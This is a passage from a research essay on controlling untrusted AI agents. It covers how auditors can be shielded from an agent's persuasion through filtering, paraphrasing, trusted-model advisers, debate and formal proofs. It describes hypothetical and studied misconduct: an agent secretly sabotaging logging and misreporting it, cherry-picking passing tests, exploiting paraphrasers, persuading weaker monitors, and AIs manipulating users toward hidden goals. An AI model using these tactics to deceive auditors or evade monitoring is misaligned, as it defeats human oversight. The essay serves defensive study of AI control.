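Explanations made people read less of the evidence. Of the people who saw an explanation, 55–57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw none. This did no visible harm, since people used the AI's wrong answers about 36% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. But the AI had no reason to misdescribe the documents, whereas an agent in the logging case would benefit if the auditor read its rationale instead of comparing the two logs.

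The obvious remedy is to show the auditor the code and the evidence first, and reveal the rationale only after the auditor has written down a provisional decision. In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence in a person's own answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting answer from the AI. This is only a correlation, and confident people may have known more to begin with. Auditors will also sometimes form a firm first impression that is wrong, and then resist a good explanation.

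### Whether to question the model under review

An auditor who doubts something will want to ask the agent about it. The evidence on what happens then comes mainly from consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. BCG's *How People Can Create & Destroy Value with Generative AI* reports that consultants who used it on a business problem did 23% worse than those who didn't. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) reports that even people the experimenters had warned about wrong answers did not challenge them.

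Challenging GPT-4 did not work well either. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the replies. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics. After further questions it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it used a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

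The study deserves some caution. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the sample as 244 consultants, so the 72 may be the subset who tried to check an answer, who could differ from their colleagues. Downes objects that the study used a model from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The model's age is the more serious objection because developers now train models quite differently, and a current coding agent may well concede as soon as an engineer objects. Questioning would still be unsafe, because an agent that concedes every objection and resubmits its work learns what its auditors look for.

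The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat and organisations to have separate AI systems criticise the output. Checking outside the chat is the better default for auditors, who can settle many doubts by running the program or searching the code. It also avoids a conversation with the model, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models persuaded people more in conversation than through a single written message.

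But a complete ban on questions would remove a way to catch the agent lying. If an agent merely omits a fact, auditors have little to hold against it, whereas a false answer to a direct question is on record, and one proven lie would justify investigating everything else the agent has submitted. The developer could keep this benefit by restricting the form of the answers. For example, an auditor could ask anything, but the agent could reply only with a file and line number, the name of a test or a command to run. If she asks which lines record permission changes, she can open the lines it names and check them. She loses nothing if she asks whether the agent is sure and it has no way to answer.

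### Work that a machine can check

The case for filtering is strongest where a machine can check the work, because the auditor then needs no argument from the agent. Ordinary tests partly do this, but they cover only the inputs that somebody tried. In formal verification, the agent writes a mathematical proof that the program has a stated property for every allowed input, and a fairly small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, prefers this to having people review AI-written code. He argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again.

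Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program a stream of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. Each proof shows that the test program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

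*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that one auditor, reading two thousand lines a day, would need 90,000 working days, or about 360 years, to read. The auditor does not have to read any of them because a checker verifies them, and flattery and time pressure do not affect it. Even if Claude had filled the proofs with false comments, the checker would still have rejected any invalid step.

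The method is also spreading to the machines that companies use. Anthropic's project proved facts about code compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more common but harder to model. Both projects examined the compiled program, so an auditor does not have to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

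### What a proof leaves to judgement

A proof that the new logging program never crashes would be correct but would give the auditor almost no information about the sabotage, because a program can stop recording permission changes without crashing. Programmers call this a logic bug, which means the software breaks a rule about what it should do, often one that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) observes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

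The auditor needs a proof of a different property. Let *T* be the list of action types that the program must record. Then the property could be:

For every action *a* whose type is in *T*, the log contains a complete record of *a* once *a* has happened.

The sabotaged program has no valid proof if *T* includes permission changes, but if the agent wrote *T* and left them out, the checker accepts the proof. So somebody still has to judge whether *T* is right, which is far easier than judging the program. *T* might have thirty entries, and the auditor can compare it with the company's own list in a few minutes. Even if *T* is right, the program can satisfy the property and still delete the record an hour later, because nobody thought to forbid it.

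Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that one has to state a property before verifying it. He teaches TLA+, a language for describing and checking software designs, and warns that it can't express some properties. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes the specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in specification being hard, but the logging example suggests they are right.

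The amount left to read varies widely. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented 13 million lines of proof for a theorem that fits on one line, and any mathematician can see that the line states the right theorem. Software can rarely be specified so briefly. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the security of the messaging service Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. That is 1/250 of the length of the proof, but our auditor would still need 13 working days to read it. An AI agent also helped to write the specifications, with human guidance.

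*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) lists what must still be trusted after a proof: the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. A mistake in any of them can undermine every proof that depends on it. Keles suggests that people stop speaking of "verified software" and state which properties of which program someone has proved. This would be a good rule for the notes auditors see. An auditor who reads "verified" may relax, but one who reads "proved not to crash on inputs under 64 megabytes" is more likely to ask what else could go wrong. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian account of the October project, points out that the proofs don't cover problems with multiple threads, so they wouldn't cover the bug the agent says it fixed in the logging program, where two threads write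 at once.

People can also miss errors in the trusted part even when everyone is honest. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how a mistake there made one theorem weaker than the company intended. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, but a dishonest model could have proved only the weaker one. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool to help its reviewers read the material, which suggests that developers should use some of the time they save on proofs to present specifications clearly.

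Auditors decide many questions that nobody can yet specify formally, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion or whether a model is ready to deploy. A company can ask its agents for proofs about the logging program, but for a recommendation to scale up a training run it will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the results of rerunning the analysis from the raw data.

### Why removing lies is not enough

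For work without proofs, an agent can badly mislead an auditor just by choosing which true statements to put in its notes, even if a developer deletes every false one.

Suppose there are 100 reasonable tests of the new logging program, and the sabotaged version fails ten of them. The agent runs many tests privately, picks 40 that pass, and truthfully reports that all 40 pass. The sabotaged version would pass 40 randomly chosen tests only about 0.4% of the time, so an auditor who thinks the 40 are a fair sample will be almost certain that the program is fine. But she has learned nothing about the program, because the agent could have found 40 passing tests for either version. She would learn more by drawing just five of the 100 tests at random, which would give her a 42% chance of finding a failure in the sabotaged version. This requires somebody other than the agent to draw up the list of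 100.

A developer can also make omissions harder by specifying in advance what every submission must contain. A form for changes to monitoring software could require the agent to list each type of action that the old version recorded and the new one does not. An agent that sabotaged the monitoring would then have to either reveal it or write something false, and a checker can find a false entry. But forms cover only the omissions that somebody anticipated.

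### What auditors lose with the context

Every restriction so far also withholds information that an auditor could have used well. Suppose another program took over recording permission changes last week, so the new logging program correctly omits them. An auditor who can't see the rationale finds a suspicious gap, and she either rejects a good change or spends an hour finding out what the rationale would have explained in one sentence.

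Leaving out context can also lead people to rely on worse clues. Warren and colleagues removed source names from their evidence documents so that familiar names would not sway people. Participants complained that they could not fully trust documents without a source. Some tried to guess the source from the format and language, and some took statistics as a sign of reliability. An auditor who cannot see where a test result came from may similarly judge it by how precise it looks, which the agent can control.

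A filter can also hide evidence against the agent. Some participants in Warren and colleagues' study said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. A rationale that misdescribes the code is a warning sign, but the auditor won't see it if the filter removes the rationale. Developers should therefore store whatever they withhold and have someone with no part in the decision compare it with the code.

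A developer that is unsure which parts of a message to show auditors can borrow the procedure that Cohen and colleagues used for their puzzles. The auditor records a decision after seeing the work and the evidence, and again after seeing the explanation. If the explanations mostly turn rejections into approvals, the developer can have a second auditor review the newly approved work without seeing the explanations. If the second auditor keeps finding real faults, the developer has a good reason to stop showing explanations for that kind of work. If the second auditor mostly agrees with the approvals, that would suggest the explanations are preventing good work from being rejected.

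## Paraphrase the messages that pass

After deciding which parts of a note an auditor may see, a developer can also reword those parts. Ideally, the paraphrase keeps the information in the message and removes whatever the untrusted model added to persuade the auditor. But experiments suggest that rewording alone does little to make a message less persuasive, and language models often change the meaning of technical statements when restating them.

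### Turn the note into a list of claims

Most of the procedure comes from research on checking AI-written text for errors, which often starts by splitting the text into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires that each claim make at most one separately checkable assertion, that the claims together cover the meaning of the original sentence, that everything the sentence names appear in at least one claim, and that no two claims repeat each other. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds that full names should replace pronouns, so that readers can understand each claim by itself.

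Splitting a statement into its parts helps prevent the common mistake of accepting the whole statement after finding evidence for only some of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that an automatic claim checker tended to make this mistake. An auditor could do the same with "the new program is faster and records everything the old one did" if the agent attached only a speed test.

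The paraphraser, which could be a person or a trusted model, then restates each claim in plain, standard wording. It copies numbers, function names and hedges such as "may" exactly, and leaves out compliments, appeals and intensifiers such as "completely". Beside each claim it lists the evidence the agent submitted, or notes that there was none. The developer stores the original note so someone can compare the two versions later.

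Suppose the agent submits this note with its change to the logging program:

> You were right last week that lost records are the most serious problem we have. I've completely eliminated it. In my tests, the old logger lost 3.1% of records when two threads wrote at once. The new one puts records in a queue and lost none at all in a 20-minute load test, and every single one of the 40 tests passes. As far as I can tell, it records all the same types of action as before. The release is an hour away, and every minute we keep the old logger, we lose evidence we can never get back.

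The auditor would see this instead:

| Claim | Evidence the agent submitted |
|---|---|
| The new program never loses records. | One 20-minute load test |
| The old program lost 3.1% of records in tests where two threads wrote at once. | Test log |
| The new program puts records in a queue. | Code, with line numbers |
| The new program lost no records in a 20-minute load test. | Test log |
| The new program passes the 40 tests submitted with it. | Test results |
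| As far as the agent can tell, the new program records the same types of action as the old one. | None |

The table leaves out the compliment, the deadline and the intensifiers. The last claim is false, because the new program no longer records permission changes. In the original, the claim is easy to miss between the good results and the alarming deadline, but in the table it is the only one with no evidence.

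The first row took some judgement because "completely eliminated" is a much broader claim than a 20-minute test can support, but it could be mistaken for mere emphasis. A paraphraser that dropped the phrase for that reason would have hidden the agent's overclaiming from the auditor.

### What a paraphrase keeps

The example makes paraphrasing look more effective than it is, because the agent happened to mention the types of action. If it had left that sentence out, the auditor would see five claims, each with at least some evidence, and nothing to suggest a problem. Paraphrasing can remove tone, rapport, emphasis and phrases chosen for their effect on a particular reader, but it keeps the claims and the agent's selection of them.

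A paraphrase usually keeps the agent's claims in their original order, though a developer can change that by sorting them under fixed headings such as "what the program no longer does". An empty heading would at least show the auditor that the agent said nothing about that subject.

Splitting a note into claims could even make it look stronger. *Averaging Bias* (2026) split 4,903 sentences from AI-written summaries into 23,121 claims, or nearly five per sentence. At that rate, a ten-sentence note becomes a table of 47 rows. In the political experiments, claim density predicted how far persuaders shifted people's opinions. If this is partly because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case, the table might impress an auditor more than the note did.

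When a developer trains its agents on auditors' approvals, wording that the paraphrase removes can't help win approval, so training doesn't reward it. This benefit doesn't depend on how auditors react to style. Training would still reward a persuasive selection of claims.

### Neutral explanations raised reliance most

The closest thing to a direct test of wording is an experiment by Marusich and colleagues with four groups of 80 people. One group saw only an AI's prediction, and the other three also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty, so these three groups differed mainly in the style of what they read. Participants in all four groups learned after every judgement whether they had been right.

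Marusich and colleagues found that neutral explanations increased people's reliance on the AI most. Somewhat persuasive explanations probably increased it too, but it fell back with extremely persuasive ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.44). People followed both right and wrong predictions more often, which is presumably why the extra reliance did not make them more accurate. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and get fewer answers right.

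The extremely persuasive style also slowed people down considerably. Fewer people outperformed the AI after reading persuasive explanations (23–24%) than after a neutral explanation (31%) or none (30%), but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rewording the extremely persuasive explanations neutrally would have moved people towards the condition in which they followed the AI most. Perhaps the exaggerated language put readers on their guard, and a paraphrase would have removed that warning. An untrusted model would probably write more subtly than a model told to be extremely persuasive, so the effect might be smaller in practice. Still, the result gives no reason to expect neutral wording to protect people from a bad argument.

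### Experiments on neutral rewriting

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested rewriting by having an OpenAI model tone down ten opinion headlines and their teasers from MSNBC, a liberal American broadcaster. In the first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". This had no significant effect on 176 conservative readers, whose trust in the headlines changed by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale.

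In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences, and trust rose by 0.27 points among 348 readers and by 0.37 among the conservatives. A newspaper would welcome this result, but it should worry a developer, because neutral wording made sceptical readers more trusting and auditors are supposed to be sceptical.

The deeper rewriting also seems to have changed more of the content. The instructions forbade adding or removing facts, but when other conservatives compared the two versions, they thought factual claims had changed in 38.1% of cases, compared with 24.0% for the word swaps. For example, one teaser announced an order making it easier for businesses to discriminate, while the new version said the order "could permit" them to. So we can't tell how much of the extra trust came from style.

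Feroz and Kunst also had six AI models simulate the readers, and all six responded to the word swaps that had not affected people. A developer should therefore not test a paraphraser by asking a model how auditors would react.

The largest effects come from rewriting that openly changed the content. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) reports on 900 people, mostly patients, who read news stories about drug studies. Half read the published story, which overstated the drug's benefits, and half read a version without the spin. The second group rated the probability that the drug would help patients 1.7 to 2.3 points lower on a 0–10 scale. But when rewriting the stories, the researchers also added cautions to all 30, for example that regulators approve fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells, and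 cut or changed expert interviews in 18.

Specialists seem to be harder to sway. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes a 2014 trial in which cancer researchers read summaries of studies where the treatment had shown no significant benefit on the main measure. Spin raised their rating of the treatment by 0.71 points. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of the summaries with and without spin. The rewriters again changed much more than style. They replaced "as effective as" with "not more effective than" and added figures on deaths and on how long patients stayed on treatment.

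The best case for rewording messages comes from hospitals. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) played 169 trainee doctors and medical students recordings of doctors handing patients over to a colleague. The recordings described each patient in either biased or neutral language. Neutral wording improved attitudes to adult patients from 25.9 to 28.5 on a scale from 9 to 45. Where the biased version blamed the patient, neutral wording also raised the share of listeners who remembered a key clinical fact from 77% to 93%, although the difference in recall across all the recordings was not significant. An agent can prejudice an auditor in a similar way by calling a failing test "flaky" or a colleague's objection "pedantic".

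Even these careful human rewriters altered a fact. In one biased recording, a patient had halved her dose because she thought her blood sugar was low, but she had never checked it. In the neutral version, she halved the dose "after experiencing hypoglycemic symptoms", which makes her guess sound better founded than it was.

### Pressure to act, and labels instead of rewording

Most of these studies measured beliefs or attitudes, but an auditor has to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions in two experiments with 14,779 participants. Models told to concentrate on facts about the issue were very good at changing attitudes but were the worst of eight groups at getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Models that could combine facts with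 emotional appeals, requests for commitment and other techniques raised it by 23.7 points. The gains came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

An auditor who thinks a change is probably fine but plans to rerun the tests first is in a similar position. A reminder that the release is an hour away might get her to approve the change without the tests, and a paraphrase would remove that reminder. But facts alone produced more than two thirds of the largest effect on signatures, so a paraphrase that kept the facts might leave most of the pressure.

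Developers could also label manipulative phrases without changing the text. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. For some of them, the interface highlighted manipulative phrases, named the tactic and explained how it might influence them. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's objective than those of people who saw no labels.

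This effect is much larger than that of any of the neutral rewrites, but the interface also told people what the AI's hidden incentive was. A developer can't tell its auditors this, because it doesn't know whether the untrusted model has a hidden goal. No group in the study read a reworded version, so the study doesn't show that labels work better than paraphrasing.

### What models change when they paraphrase

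Language models can change the meaning of a text even when their paraphrase is fluent. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five models made single sentences more or less certain when paraphrasing them. The models changed the certainty of 37.5–64% of scientific findings and 24–38% of sentences from radiology reports. Most of the models raised it at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as one possible explanation of an X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

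The five models were most likely to add certainty to the least certain findings, and four of them strengthened 50–75% of those findings. An untrusted model could exploit this by hedging a false claim and letting the paraphraser remove the hedge. The auditor would then read an unhedged claim, while the stored original would show only that the agent had been unsure.

Instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty lowered the average rate for scientific findings a little, from 50.6% to 40.1%. If each claim in a note independently had a 40.1% chance of changing, a note with five claims would have a 92% chance of at least one change. At 11%, the lowest rate Belem and colleagues found for any model on single sentences, the chance would still be 44%. Many of these changes are probably minor, since people who compared the sentences often disagreed about which was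 more certain.

A developer also can't count on a bigger model to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the radiology sentences, hardly fewer than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse. Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40% after paraphrasing its own output four more times. Anyone who needs a second version of a note should therefore paraphrase the agent's original again.

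Models also drop the limits on a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original scientific texts. Even when told to be accurate, three of the ten models drew broader conclusions than the original in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones.

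These errors matter most in technical work, where the qualification is often the most important part of the claim. A paraphrase that changes "lost no records in a 20-minute load test" to "loses no records under load" turns the result of one test into a prediction about every busy day. An auditor decides what else to test largely by looking at what the tests left out, so a paraphrase that hides these gaps could make her more willing to approve than the agent's own note would have.

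A rewrite can add confidence even when nobody asks for it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which readers rated political paragraphs without being told that people had written some of them with an AI's help. Writers who had used the AI seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Their paragraphs were also 2.87 points more persuasive where the AI had most changed readers' impressions, but not significantly more persuasive where it had changed them little. An agent's note is already written by an AI, so paraphrasing it would probably add less confidence.

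Slant can survive simplification too. Yun and colleagues had 22 models rewrite the cancer summaries in language for a ten-year-old. Three models scored the rewrites, and rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the source had contained spin, though the study found models more susceptible to spin than human experts. Many of the 22 could recognise spin when asked directly, so a developer should have the paraphraser check for overclaiming in a separate step before it rewords anything.

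### Check the paraphrase against the original

A checker can split the original message and its paraphrase into claims and match them. A claim that appears only in the original was omitted, and one that appears only in the paraphrase was invented. For each matched pair, the checker compares the numbers, the scope and the certainty.

Splitting text into claims is fairly reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from AI-written answers. One claim misstated the original, and 13 others made no sense without their context. Comparing claims is harder. The automatic judge that Belem and colleagues used agreed only moderately with the average human view of which sentence was more certain (a correlation of 0.47), though a typical person agreed with that average even less (0.34).

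Checking claim by claim is still better than asking whether the paraphrase seems faithful overall, because people's judgements of a whole text are a poor guide to its parts, as *Averaging Bias* argues. Each row should also link to the sentence it came from. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims improved fact-checking when each part came with its own evidence, but could fail to help, or even make it worse, when the evidence was coarse or the verdicts on the parts were unreliable.

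People aren't good checkers by default. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, even though the paragraphs expressed the writers' own opinions and the writers disliked many of the changes in principle. Warning them about the changes made no difference.

The researchers reduced the exaggeration by 55% when they generated several versions and used trained models to pick the one predicted to distort least. An instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce it. A developer could likewise request several paraphrases and keep the one with the fewest mismatches. This would not catch a lie in the agent's note, because a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is also false.

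### When paraphrasing is worth having

Paraphrasing is a weak protection for an auditor who is deciding whether a technical argument is sound, because an AI seems to change people's beliefs more through its claims than through its style. Paraphrasing can also distort the caveats she needs. It makes more sense for messages that persuade mainly through their wording and need less precision, such as requests for urgent approval or complaints about an earlier rejection. It also makes sense where the developer trains its agents on auditors' decisions, because it stops training from refining the wording that auditors see.

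For technical notes, a developer can get much of the benefit of paraphrasing by deleting the compliments and deadlines, keeping the agent's technical sentences exactly as written, and labeling each claim with the evidence submitted for it. In the logging example, the most useful entry in the table was "None" beside the claim about types of action, and that label would work just as well beside the agent's own sentence.

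## Place a trusted weaker model between the AI and the auditors

Besides paraphrasing the agent's note, a trusted model could read the code and tell the auditor where the note doesn't match it. But the developer trusts this model largely because it is weak, and a weak model may not be able to work out what the code change does. There is decent evidence that such a model can warn people when an AI is pressuring them, but much less evidence that it can judge technical work beyond its own ability.

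### Replacing, screening and advising

The trusted model can replace the agent's messages with its own report, screen them and withhold some, or read them alongside the auditor and give advice. The choice matters most when the trusted model makes a mistake.

If the trusted model's report replaces the messages, the auditor reads only what the trusted model wrote. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing systems of AI agents, includes a design of this kind, in which one model summarises all the untrusted content and the model that takes actions sees only the summary. This removes most of the untrusted agent's own phrasing. But if the trusted model overlooks that the new logging program has stopped recording permission changes, its report won't mention this, and the auditor has nothing to compare the report with. The trusted model can also add errors, since models often drop hedges and limits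 even when they are only paraphrasing.

A trusted model that screens messages delivers some of them unchanged and withholds the rest. When it misses a harmful message, the auditor reads the untrusted model's original words, perhaps less warily than usual because she knows the trusted model has already checked them. When it withholds a harmless explanation, she may reject a good change without learning that the explanation existed. If a placeholder marked each withheld message, she would at least know to ask a colleague to look at it.

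An advising model sends the auditor private notes about the agent's messages without altering or blocking them. A false alarm takes some of her time, but she can read the passage and overrule the warning. If the adviser fails to flag a manipulative message, she is about as exposed as she would have been without the adviser, unless she assumes that no warning means the message is safe. An unreliable trusted model therefore does the least harm as an adviser out of the three roles, but everything the agent writes still reaches the auditor.

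### An adviser that more than halved manipulation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the advising role. In the study, 120 people each made four decisions, chatting with an AI before or while they decided. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, and in the other two it gave honest help. Some participants also had an adviser, called a warden. This second, somewhat weaker model read the conversation and, after each message from the AI, either stayed silent or privately warned the person. It could not block or change anything.

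The steering success rate (the share of decisions that went the way the AI with a hidden goal wanted) was 65.4% without the adviser and 30.4% with it. When the AI was honest, the adviser lowered the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. Whether the adviser helps overall depends on how often the AI is dishonest.

| Scenario | Hidden goal | Fall in steering success (pp) | Effect when the AI was honest |
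|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Sell a worse fund that pays the broker a high fee | 45 | The adviser encouraged some people's worries about the worst case, at the expense of average returns |
| File access | Get access to the user's entire home folder | 39 | People usually offered narrower access instead of refusing |
| Board pitch | Win support for a bold strategy with a worse likely payoff | 38 | More people chose the better strategy |
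| Hiring | Get the weaker candidate hired | 19 | The adviser too often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

The fall in the hiring scenario was not statistically significant. Each scenario had only about 60 conversations with a dishonest AI, split between people with and without an adviser, so the hiring result may differ from the others partly by chance.

But a plausible reason for the weak result is that the adviser had no clear calculation or rule to point to when people were choosing between two candidates. In the investment scenario, it could tell people to stick to their own calculation of expected returns. In the file scenario, it could point out that building a website doesn't require access to every personal file. Honest consultants also raise doubts about a favourite candidate, just as dishonest ones do. In one false alarm, the adviser warned a participant that the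 AI was trying to change their choice, when the AI had only raised concerns about that candidate.

Auditors face both kinds of decision. An adviser can point to a specific violation when a rule forbids any change that reduces what the monitoring records. But when auditors must judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, honest and dishonest agents will both discuss strengths and weaknesses, and the adviser may do no better than it did in hiring.

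Wachowiak and colleagues also gave the AI some participants' personality scores and answers to questions about their knowledge. This did not significantly change the AI's success in any scenario. However, the estimates ranged from 19 points lower to 20 points higher, so the study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect.

### Much weaker advisers also helped, in simulations

Wachowiak and colleagues compared advisers of different strength in 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with AI models in place of the people. Within each family of models, the strongest tried to manipulate the weakest. Its steering success rate was 34.7% without an adviser and 12.3% with one. Honest agents' success also fell by 14.8 points, a larger drop than in the human study.

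An adviser no more capable than the model it was protecting cut the rate to 13.5%, and one as strong as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. The weakest adviser therefore lowered the rate by about 21 percentage points, and the strongest lowered it by less than three more. This is encouraging for a developer whose trusted model is much weaker than its untrusted one.

However, the simulated targets followed the adviser's warnings against a dishonest AI much more closely than people did. The adviser in the human study was also only modestly weaker than the manipulator. The adviser was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the manipulator was Gemini 3 Flash, the next generation of Google's fast models. Nobody has yet shown that people do as well with a much weaker adviser.

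The adviser needs to explain its warnings. In the simulations, steering success was 23 points lower when the adviser could say what was wrong than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. Instructing the targets to be sceptical also worked fairly well, although several advisers worked better. That comparison would be worth repeating with auditors, because a standing instruction is much cheaper than a second model.

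The larger doubt is whether the adviser would help against a message with no obvious signs of manipulation. It was instructed to look for false urgency, claims of authority, guilt, suspicious claims and growing pressure, most of which a model can recognise without knowing much about the subject. A calm note that lists forty passing tests contains none of these, and the political experiments suggest that AI persuades mainly through factual claims. To help against such a note, the adviser would have to understand the code.

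### When the trusted model can't follow the work

A trusted model that could not have written the new logging program may not notice what is missing from it. Checking work is usually easier than doing it, so the trusted model can check some work that it could not have done itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that models that solved 60–74% of a set of problems judged 76–91% of proposed solutions correctly. But it is unclear how far beyond its own ability a model can check work, and an agent that wants to hide something can choose work that is too hard for the trusted model to check.

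Weak judges also undervalue strong work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers to multiple-choice questions against its own. The judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones, because it marked a correct answer wrong whenever it had got the question wrong itself. A judge that can read an explanation should do better, but a trusted model is still likely to raise false alarms about work that only the untrusted model can do, and that work is the main reason for using the untrusted model.

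One remedy is to give the weak judge a critic. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming problems or grid puzzles and argue for its solution, while a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In one condition, a second copy of the strong model also examined the solution and said whether it agreed. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Across five pairs of strong and weak models, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in two. Where the critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

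In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it. In one pair, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it seems sensible that an adviser helps an auditor if it knows something she doesn't and she checks what it tells her. Otherwise, it may just lead her to check less.

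The useful critics in these experiments were as strong as the model under review, which is a problem for a developer that doesn't trust that model. A second copy of the untrusted model might conceal sabotage, so its approval is weak evidence that the program is safe. Its objections can still be useful if they name an input on which the program fails, because the auditor can run the program on that input to check. A developer could reasonably let an untrusted critic raise such objections while giving its approval no weight.

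### Debate helped people more reliably than weaker models

In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of two-answer questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The experimenters arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

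The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a very small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It did no better than random guessing after reading the debates, which shows that a weaker model can itself be swayed by what it reads.

These results undermine the idea that an intermediary removes the problem of persuasion. If the untrusted model can argue with the trusted model, the developer has to worry that it could persuade either the trusted model or the auditor, and the auditor may never see the argument that convinced the trusted model. The results don't mean that a person should replace the trusted model as the judge. People gained more than the larger AI judges did, but they still finished far below them because those models knew much more about the topics to begin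 with.

Elasky and colleagues suggest testing a critic before relying on it by measuring whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. A developer could test the trusted model in the same way, using old code changes with known faults. If the trusted model finds no faults that the auditors miss, it isn't worth placing between them and the AI.

### Let the reader pass on only fixed values

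Software security researchers have worked for several years on a related problem called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or bug report and an AI agent that reads the text obeys them. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed defending against it by splitting the work between two models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text without access to tools, and a privileged model that uses the tools and never sees the text. The privileged model can move the quarantined model's results around without reading them, for instance by putting an address into an email.

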